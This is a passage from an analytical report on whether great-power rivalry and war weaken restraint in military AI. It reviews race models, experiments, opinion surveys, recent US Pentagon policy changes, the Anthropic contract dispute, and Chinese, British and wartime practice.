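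Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the missile race of the 1950s, treating the American build-up as the risky behaviour of a state that thinks it is behind. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a weapons programme, but it is weak evidence that the United States cut corners on safety, because the number of missiles doesn't measure how safe they were.

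The danger also depends on whether the loser fields its system. In the basic model only the winner does, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which both sides' precautions affect the risk. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, equal responsibility for the risk can halve the level of safety each side chooses.

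*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) goes further and assumes that every competitor ends up with a working product, so the least restrained one determines the chance of catastrophe. If one side is already reckless, the others gain nothing by being careful. In equilibrium they therefore all choose the same level of restraint, and the player who most wants to win determines what that level can be. Polborn also finds that two rivals can be the worst case, because with more competitors a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add to the danger. Game theory therefore does not settle whether a third military power would make a contest between two others more or less safe.

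### Could self-interest favour restraint?

The models so far take the level of enmity as given and offer the competitors no way to make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to drop out of a race by sharing some of its discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get access to civilian technology in return.

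The leader can't simply pay the laggard to stop racing. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can keep the money and carry on racing. If it pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to be a threat. The laggard can foresee this, so it won't agree. Sharing knowledge solves the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise.

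When the rewards for being first are high, states can avoid a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind can't make the leader offer a deal. Stafford and Trager found that such a deal can survive imperfect monitoring, which is encouraging because governments can't easily inspect each other's software.

This bargain would be hard to apply to military AI. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader who hides a discovery often can't profit from it, because selling a product would reveal it. That is reasonable for commercial technology, but an armed force can keep a capability secret for years and still benefit from it in a war. The Cold War offers some precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy, but this bargain would also require the leader to share other useful discoveries. Better safety methods might also lead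 to risk compensation, with the laggard feeling ready to field the weapon it had promised to forgo.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could favour a pause on superintelligence even without such a trade. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each choose either to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of disaster. The harm from a disaster, C, can be many times larger than the benefit of winning safely, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

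A simplified version of their model shows why this matters. Assume that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, a state that races alone is sure to win, and only the winner's safety counts. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win worth 1. The payoffs to one state are then:

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
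| Races | Pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 |

When C is 1, the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When C is 4, it does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. The change happens when C is about 2.3. Above that level, the obstacle to both states pausing is a lack of trust, and a credible promise from each side would overcome it. Roussel and colleagues call this the "Trust" world. Their full model also includes conditions in which both states pause without needing reassurance, both race, or only the leader pauses.

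The argument is sound, but it depends on how bad governments believe a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly expect a disaster to be worse, but they rely mostly on expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, which are uncertain guides to what a defence ministry believes. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's 15 per cent figure comes from surveys about very advanced AI and can't be applied to weapons. A drone attack on the wrong vehicle is terrible for the people inside but doesn't threaten the state that launched the drone. The case for pausing out of self-interest is much stronger for AI in nuclear early warning, where an error could destroy both sides.

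### A race experiment with 338 people

The models assume that competitors are rational. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, 44 per cent of them South African. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

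In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself:

| Player's choice | Payoff if the opponent chose Safe | Payoff if the opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The player who had moved further won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose it in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

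Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data didn't support them. Participants with a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those with a maximum of 60 per cent. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The design may partly explain the first result. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the prize. Even in the riskiest group, that choice carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

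When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants tended to copy their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponents and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

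The experiment also can't show that competition itself made people reckless, because it had no comparison group that developed the technology without a rival. Participants risked only their own earnings, whereas a military accident can kill other people. The copying result still suggests that one side's visible corner-cutting could spread to the other in an arms race, but it is a correlation from a game among strangers.

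### Does a rival's programme change public opinion?

A democratic government may also hold back because voters dislike a weapon. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, a majority of Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons, as did a majority of the military personnel in her sample. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of her question but gave some respondents extra information about the circumstances. Support rose when respondents learned that adversaries were already developing the weapons. Horowitz told a student newspaper, in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that people's moral qualms go away at that point.

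*How not to measure the public conscience* (Carpenter, 2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, criticised the experiment, and Horowitz replied on the same site in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Campaigners for a ban argue that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, so it matters whether researchers should mention a rival when they measure that conscience. Horowitz's method is the right one for the narrower question of how rivalry affects opinion, because answering it requires comparing opinion with and without a rival.

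Later research partly supports him. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, also found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people heard that rivals were developing them. Support rose too when people heard that allies were developing them, which is hard to explain by fear. Some respondents may have taken other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons were normal.

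Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend less on who the enemy is than on the risk of hitting the wrong targets. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This made no significant difference to support, but information about the risk did.

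*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. People who favoured the use of military force were more supportive of military AI, as were Europeans who distrusted Russia. The strongest predictor of support was whether people thought AI was beneficial in general. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers expected. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The survey can't show that distrust of Russia caused support for military AI, because Europeans who distrust Russia may differ from other Europeans in many other ways.

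These studies suggest that a rival's programme can weaken one source of restraint. But they measure whether people want their country to have a weapon, not whether they want it before it works. The American officers in Lushenko's experiment, who know more about such systems, did not trust a technology more when China or Russia had adopted it.

### Where the models fit armed forces badly

Each model treats a state as a single decision-maker that knows the risk and chooses a level of safety, but armed forces divide that knowledge and authority among commanders, buyers, contractors, testers and lawyers. With the Patriot, for example, testers had found a fault that nobody fixed. A minister can therefore field an unsafe system without choosing to accept the risk. Reducing hostility with a rival would not prevent that kind of failure.

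The models also assume a single prize that somebody wins once. This may suit a race for superintelligence, but most military AI brings smaller advantages that a rival can copy or counter. A ministry that loses one round can compete in the next, so it has less reason to gamble than the models imply. Bova and colleagues show that dividing the prize has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity, although they were writing about firms. However, both sides usually field their systems, which adds to the danger.

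The models also assume that the competitors share the harm. Stafford and colleagues checked a version in which a disaster mainly hurts the state that caused it, and their main results held. None of these models covers a weapon whose errors mostly harm civilians in a third country. In that case, a state that cared only about itself would have less reason for restraint than any of the formulas imply.

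Finally, the models assume a trade-off between safety and performance. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two can go together, and for much military AI they do. A Patriot missile system that shoots down friendly aircraft is both unsafe and a bad weapon, so the tests that would make it safer would also make it more effective. But the trade-off is real when speed itself creates the danger. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, because waiting for orders could have meant losing the war. He knew that this raised the risk of an unintended war. Removing a human check from a targeting system to save time is a similar choice. The models are therefore a better guide to decisions about human control than to decisions about whether to fix an unreliable system.

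## Has great-power rivalry loosened peacetime rules on military AI?

The models do not show whether real governments give up safety for speed because they fear a rival. The competition between the United States and China is the obvious case to examine, and the public record is far more complete on the American side. American rules on military AI have loosened since 2025, at least on paper. It is harder to show that China was the reason, because the rivalry was already intense when earlier administrations wrote more cautious rules.

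### Is there an AI arms race?

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. He found American spending on AI far too small to meet Wallace's test, which also requires a rival's spending to surge at the same time. He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma.

Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster than people could, "even if they're bad". If speed wins battles, each side has a reason to hand more decisions to machines, and both could end up with less control over a war and no lasting advantage.

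His other worry was inadequate testing. Armed forces accept accidents as part of their work. More than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. A force that believes it is in a race may accept more of that risk and field AI early. Slow procurement wouldn't prevent this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's top buyer later called "acquisition malpractice".

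The case against calling this an arms race has weakened since 2021. Spending measures a race in battleships better than a race in software, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Scharre himself notes that some scholars define arms races without any numerical threshold. He also discounted private investment in AI because most of it doesn't go into weapons. But the armed forces now want to use the same models as everyone else. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, plans in its AI strategy to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment (Department of War, 2026).

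Government spending is growing too. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Tripling would far exceed Wallace's 10 per cent growth threshold, but that threshold applies to total military spending, and the request presumably covers much equipment without AI. The request also doesn't show that China's spending rose at the same time, or that either country was reacting to the other.

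Whether countries are really in an "AI arms race" matters less for safety than what officials believe. Scharre advised governments not to claim to be in one, because doing so could encourage other countries to cut their tests. Hegseth used that phrase in the strategy he issued in January 2026.

### American rules before 2025

The stated purpose of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and the Pentagon reviews the weapons for compliance. The revised version of 25 January 2023 keeps this requirement, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

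The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" sets no minimum. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that a weapon counts as autonomous if it is able and authorised to select and engage targets without human intervention. But a semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "discrete group of potential targets", and it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets this phrase. In theory, an operator could approve an attack on a formation of tanks and leave the software to recognise it.

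The definitions also fit decision-support systems poorly. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should now include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Finally, the directive is departmental policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

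In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which built on the Department of Defense's 2020 ethical principles. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, the tenets stress oversight across the department, verification, "real-time monitoring" and cooperation with allies on norms. The tenets are guidelines and do not bind officials as a formal instruction would. The department followed with a more detailed plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway.

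Keeping up with a rival is neither part of the directive's stated purpose nor a main theme of the tenets. Yet rivalry was already a major theme of American policy. In 2020 Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief buyer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". President Biden's National Security Strategy described China as increasingly able to reshape the international order. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, nevertheless describes his approach to AI in defence as favouring regulation over integration. Competition with China and formal caution therefore coexisted for several years.

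The rules in that period were stricter than today's, but the Pentagon did not yet have the means to carry them out. A 2019 RAND assessment, which Scharre quotes, found its testing processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

### The "AI-first" strategy

The Department of War's strategy is a six-page memo that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and started seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to support decisions from the planning of a campaign to the final steps of an attack. Several of his other orders bear directly on restraint:

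- He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they hold up experiments and fielding.
- He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. On a plain reading this could include the 2021 tenets and even Directive 3000.09.
- He wanted troops to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them.
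- He asked for monthly figures on how fast the projects field AI, but not for figures on errors or accidents.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. This is the trade-off between safety and speed that the race models describe, and few defence ministers have stated it so plainly.

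Rivals are part of his justification. He wrote of "our adversaries" and of a race that would last for the foreseeable future, but named no country. He also attributed the race to the pace of innovation in America's private sector, and blamed delay on old bureaucratic habits. He believed the United States was ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a comfortable margin can take more precautions, so a government following that logic would cut safety only if it thought its lead was small or losing would be terrible.

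Other officials have been more explicit about China. On 23 September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk, an American trade publication. He spoke hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States for a summit that produced an understanding on AI. However, Stanley was defending AI development in general, not a particular weapon or shorter testing.

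On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported it as an order to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the explicit purpose was to keep up with rapidly evolving capabilities, a reason based more on technology than on rivalry. The update could add safeguards as well as remove them. It was due by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

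Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote a letter questioning the haste. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly-fire deaths. He also warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, and that other countries might then restrict American access to bases. Rivalry can be a reason to test more, because an enemy will look for the faults that testing missed.

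### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The clearest case of officials using rivals to justify less human control is the Pentagon's unpublished doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the text in June, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action. It then describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

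According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Work raised a similar worry ten years earlier. Because officials wrote the doctrine as an internal document, it is better evidence of what they think than a speech would be.

The passage is still a forecast, not permission to use such weapons. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it doesn't supply them. It leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and adds material on reducing harm to civilians. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

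The doctrine is hard to attribute to the present government alone. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the update followed a process lasting several years, so the work probably began under President Biden. Bloomberg also could not establish whether the document reflected lessons from the recent US war with Iran.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to get autonomous and robotic systems into use faster. It would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of an armed service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), describes the command as still a concept, with a target date of 1 October 2027. It says the president can create the command under existing law, but Congress may need to grant the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth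 wants. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* says instead that Congress must approve the command itself.

Hegseth mainly argued that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly, which he called the lesson of Ukraine, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, says the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. The war in Ukraine and slow procurement therefore feature more prominently than China, although China is in the background of any American plan for future war.

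If Ding is right about military software, bringing operators and engineers together, as Hegseth proposes, could expose faults earlier. But the command would still need to keep independent testers who can stop a bad system.

Other Pentagon steps offer mixed evidence that the rules have loosened. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. That might remove pointless duplication or leave a first reviewer's mistake uncaught.

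New software rules that took effect in the same month strengthened restraint. They require a person to review and approve any AI-written change to functions that are critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Pentagon adopted these rules during its push for speed, so it has not treated every safeguard as an obstacle.

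### What auditors found inside the Pentagon

The best recent evidence of what Pentagon staff do, rather than what their leaders say they want, is a review that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026. The GAO, which examined the Aegis tests in 1988 under an earlier name, surveyed officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

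KJZZ reports that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service.

Teams that found a risk had at least looked for one, so the first of these figures is less alarming than it sounds. The four projects out of line with the tenets are a bigger concern, although Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some of the 10 were at an early stage. The answers on monitoring may matter most, because a force that does not monitor a system in use may discover a failure only through an accident.

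Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The GAO chose the projects itself and the sample was small, so the results can't be generalised to the other 290 or so. Officials were also describing their own work and had some reason to present it favourably. Without comparable figures from before 2025, the review can't show that compliance has fallen.

The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were still incomplete in April. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured, an explanation unrelated to competition with a rival power.

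The council that coordinates this work had also stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials said other tasks, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The new administration did not start the lapse, which began before Trump returned to office and ended while Hegseth was in charge. The council also had no formal charter, although the Department of Defense's plan had called for one.

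ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to issue a charter and address the staff shortage. NPR confirmed that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the review came out.

Hegseth made a larger cut to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the realistic testing of major weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 he ordered the office to go from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Staffing later recovered in part. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that a year later the GAO found that the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, or programmes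 outside their expertise, and that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

The cut to the testing office is the strongest evidence that restraint has weakened in practice, because it affected staff rather than the wording of a policy. The office covers all kinds of weapons, so the damage extends beyond AI, but AI systems badly need this kind of testing. Hegseth said the cut would save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient and lethal. Competition may have influenced his idea of efficiency, but he did not present the cut as a response to China.

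### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, supplies tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces have used them in operations against Iran. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, says the company had cut an initial 25 pages of restrictions to these two conditions.

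Hegseth considered the restrictions unacceptable. In the January strategy he had ordered the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. A serious argument for his position is that an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for how its forces behave, and that commanders can't easily plan around a tool whose maker might object to how they use it.

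Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company also held that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could overturn the first argument because it is about today's systems, but the second would still apply to a system that never made a mistake.

A clause allowing "any lawful use" sets few specific limits on autonomous weapons. No treaty specifically bans them, and the American requirement for human judgement is a departmental policy that the president has since told the Pentagon to update. A company that accepts the clause therefore relies on the Pentagon to keep its own rules. The Pentagon says that its AI doesn't choose or strike targets by itself, so the dispute was more about who could limit what American forces might do later than about what they were already doing.

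The dispute escalated quickly after Anthropic rejected the new contract terms. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion of a major American technology company. On 5 March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which restricted the use of its technology in military contracts, according to a Reuters report cited by a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

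In mid-July several large contractors received a letter giving them until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from software used in weapons and control systems in their work for the Air Force. About a month later they learned that they did not have to do so immediately, though as of mid-August the outcome of litigation could still change that.

Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. A recently departed official told the New York Times that giving it up completely would be like "unilateral disarmament". Stanley later used the same phrase to argue against slowing AI down. The former official, though, was using fear of rivals to argue for keeping a supplier that insisted on limits.

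A wish to control suppliers explains the events more directly than rivalry with China does. If staying ahead of China had been Hegseth's only concern, excluding one of the most capable American models would have been odd. He may have reasoned, though, that punishing one company would make the others comply and speed up adoption in the long run.

Some members of Congress want to set limits by statute, which would be harder for a defence secretary to waive than a directive or a memo. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons. In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons.

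### China and Britain

China's official position on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than it sounds. At UN talks in 2018, its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They have since defined the unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. Under China's definition, such a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started. No sensible commander would want a weapon like that, so China would lose very little by giving it up.

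Chinese developers are working on many kinds of military AI. Grantland and colleagues list research on coordinating swarms of drones and four-legged ground robots, and an autonomous combat vehicle, unveiled in 2025 by the state-owned company Norinco, that runs on the Chinese model DeepSeek. They also quote a Brookings report in which Elsa Kania found that outsiders could not assess with high confidence how mature these capabilities were, or whether China had fielded weapons with more autonomy. A prototype at an exhibition is evidence of ambition, and it may have been built to impress foreigners.

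China's political system could favour either restraint or automation. The army answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders insist on absolute command over it, and a weapon that acts unpredictably would threaten that command. But the same leaders may trust software more than they trust ambitious officers, which would make party control a reason to automate. Public evidence doesn't show which consideration matters more to them.

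Slow fielding of military AI in China would not prove restraint either, because practical limits could also explain it. American export controls have forced Chinese defence firms to work with older chips, and Chinese forces have had little recent combat in which to test their systems.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official American panel, predicted that America's rivals Russia and China would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. The commission still wanted the Pentagon to improve its own testing rather than match theirs, and to warn others that unsafe systems could cause a war by accident.

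Britain is a useful comparison because it is a close American ally with many of the same adversaries. The Cove summarises British policy as "appropriate human oversight", a phrase from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024, within a wider framework that includes a commitment to "meaningful human control". Campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer that second phrase to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the British version adds that the degree of human involvement depends on the context. In October 2025 the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork*, a report by its senior officers for responsible AI.

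British policy may be about to change. In mid-2026 the Russian news site 72news.ru, citing the Financial Times, reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This is a single second-hand line that gives no conditions or reasons, so it is weak evidence that the government has decided anything. At least until the end of 2025, Britain kept its published commitments to human control despite a hostile Russia and a major war in Europe.

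### Rivalry or something else?

| Change in American policy | President | Effect on restraint | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | Obama, Biden | Requires human judgement and reviews | Preventing failures and unintended attacks |
| Six tenets, 2021 | Biden | Encourage oversight and monitoring | Responsible use, norms shared with allies |
| Cuts to the testing office, 2025 | Trump | Weaken independent testing | Savings and efficiency |
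| "AI-first" strategy, January 2026 | Trump | Treats some tests as obstacles | A race with unnamed adversaries, commercial progress |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Trump, after several years' work | Foresees less human control | Speed of war, adversaries' advances |
| Order to update the directive, June 2026 | Trump | Not yet clear | Changing technology |
| Autonomous warfare command, September 2026 | Trump | Speeds up fielding | Lessons from Ukraine, slow procurement |

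The timing of the loosening best fits a change of government. The United States competed with China throughout the Biden years, when the Pentagon adopted the tenets and kept the directive's core requirement. Most of the loosening came after January 2025, and it included changes that China could not plausibly have prompted. The cuts to the testing office affected every kind of weapon, and Grantland and colleagues describe a broader effort by the Trump administration to lift AI regulation at federal and state level. An administration that dislikes regulation in general would probably have loosened some military rules even without a rival.

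This explanation has gaps. The responsible AI council stopped meeting while Biden was still president, and work on the targeting doctrine probably began under him. Tension with China may have grown since 2021, and rivalry could have had a delayed effect. Hindustan Times reports that American experts estimate that China's most advanced models trail American ones by about six months or less. A lead that small could alarm officials who had felt safe with a larger one.

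Better technology explains why armed forces want more AI now. In 2021 no general-purpose model could have drafted a battle plan. By September 2026, according to Stanley, up to 2 million people a week were using the Pentagon's own AI platform. Better technology is also a fair reason to revise a directive from 2012. But it can't explain the cuts in testing, because if models change every few months, the Pentagon needs more testers.

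Industry has influence too. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports a decision to give stable, long-term funding to Maven, Palantir's targeting and command system. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, are co-leading a Pentagon study of future warfare, although their companies could profit from its conclusions. But companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic lost favour by insisting on limits, and in September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief rejected a slowdown that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported.

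Rivalry still matters as a justification, and probably as a motive. A defence secretary who wants to remove a safety review can win more support by invoking a race than by complaining about paperwork. The evidence that rivalry had a real effect is best for the targeting doctrine, where officials linked adversaries to a specific reduction in human control in an internal document. The evidence is much weaker for the shortage of responsible AI staff and the cuts to the testing office, for which officials gave administrative and budgetary reasons. This pattern fits the race models, because they also explain cuts in human control better than cuts in testing.

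## What does fighting a war do to restraint?

An armed force at war has stronger reasons to adopt AI quickly than one that merely has a rival, because a delay of a few weeks can get its soldiers killed. It also finds out quickly whether a weapon works. The recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran suggest that armed forces learn fast from AI failures that hurt their own side, and more slowly from failures that kill civilians on the other side.

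### Why armed forces at war hurry

The simplest pressure to abandon restraint is that soldiers are dying now, while the harm an untested system might do is uncertain. In *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." In the race models, a country accepts the most risk when enmity is highest, and a country fighting for its survival is close to that level.

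Electronic jamming also gives militaries a technical reason to make drones more autonomous. A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its pilot, and an enemy can cut it. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomous systems. If a rule required a person to steer every drone all the way to its target, many drones would miss.

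Ukraine is also short of people. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Russia has far more soldiers and that machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. Software that lets one operator run several drones is valuable to such an army, even if the operator pays less attention to each drone.

Finally, commanders want more targets sooner. This pressure can also affect a force much stronger than its enemy, because it comes from the plan of attack and doesn't require a shortage of soldiers.

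### Why war can also make them careful

Drone operators find out within minutes whether the software kept tracking its target, and they can stop using a tool that keeps failing. Kempkey and colleagues write that the war in Ukraine has shortened development cycles from years to months. Short cycles can give users the early input into design that Ding recommends. Kempkey and colleagues also accept that war could make armed forces more averse to unpredictable systems, since a failure might be devastating.

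Soldiers have reason to fear such failures because they could be hit themselves. One expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians, which he considered a serious limit on full autonomy. But the fear of friendly fire does not always stop a military from using a system. The US Army took the Patriot to war in 2003 although it knew from tests that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

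Countries that depend on foreign weapons, money or bases also have to consider how their conduct looks abroad. For example, UNITED24 Media published a long article in English on whether Ukraine must justify its battlefield AI, which suggests that foreign opinion matters to Ukraine. War can even produce new rules, as when the Union army adopted the Lieber Code during the American Civil War.

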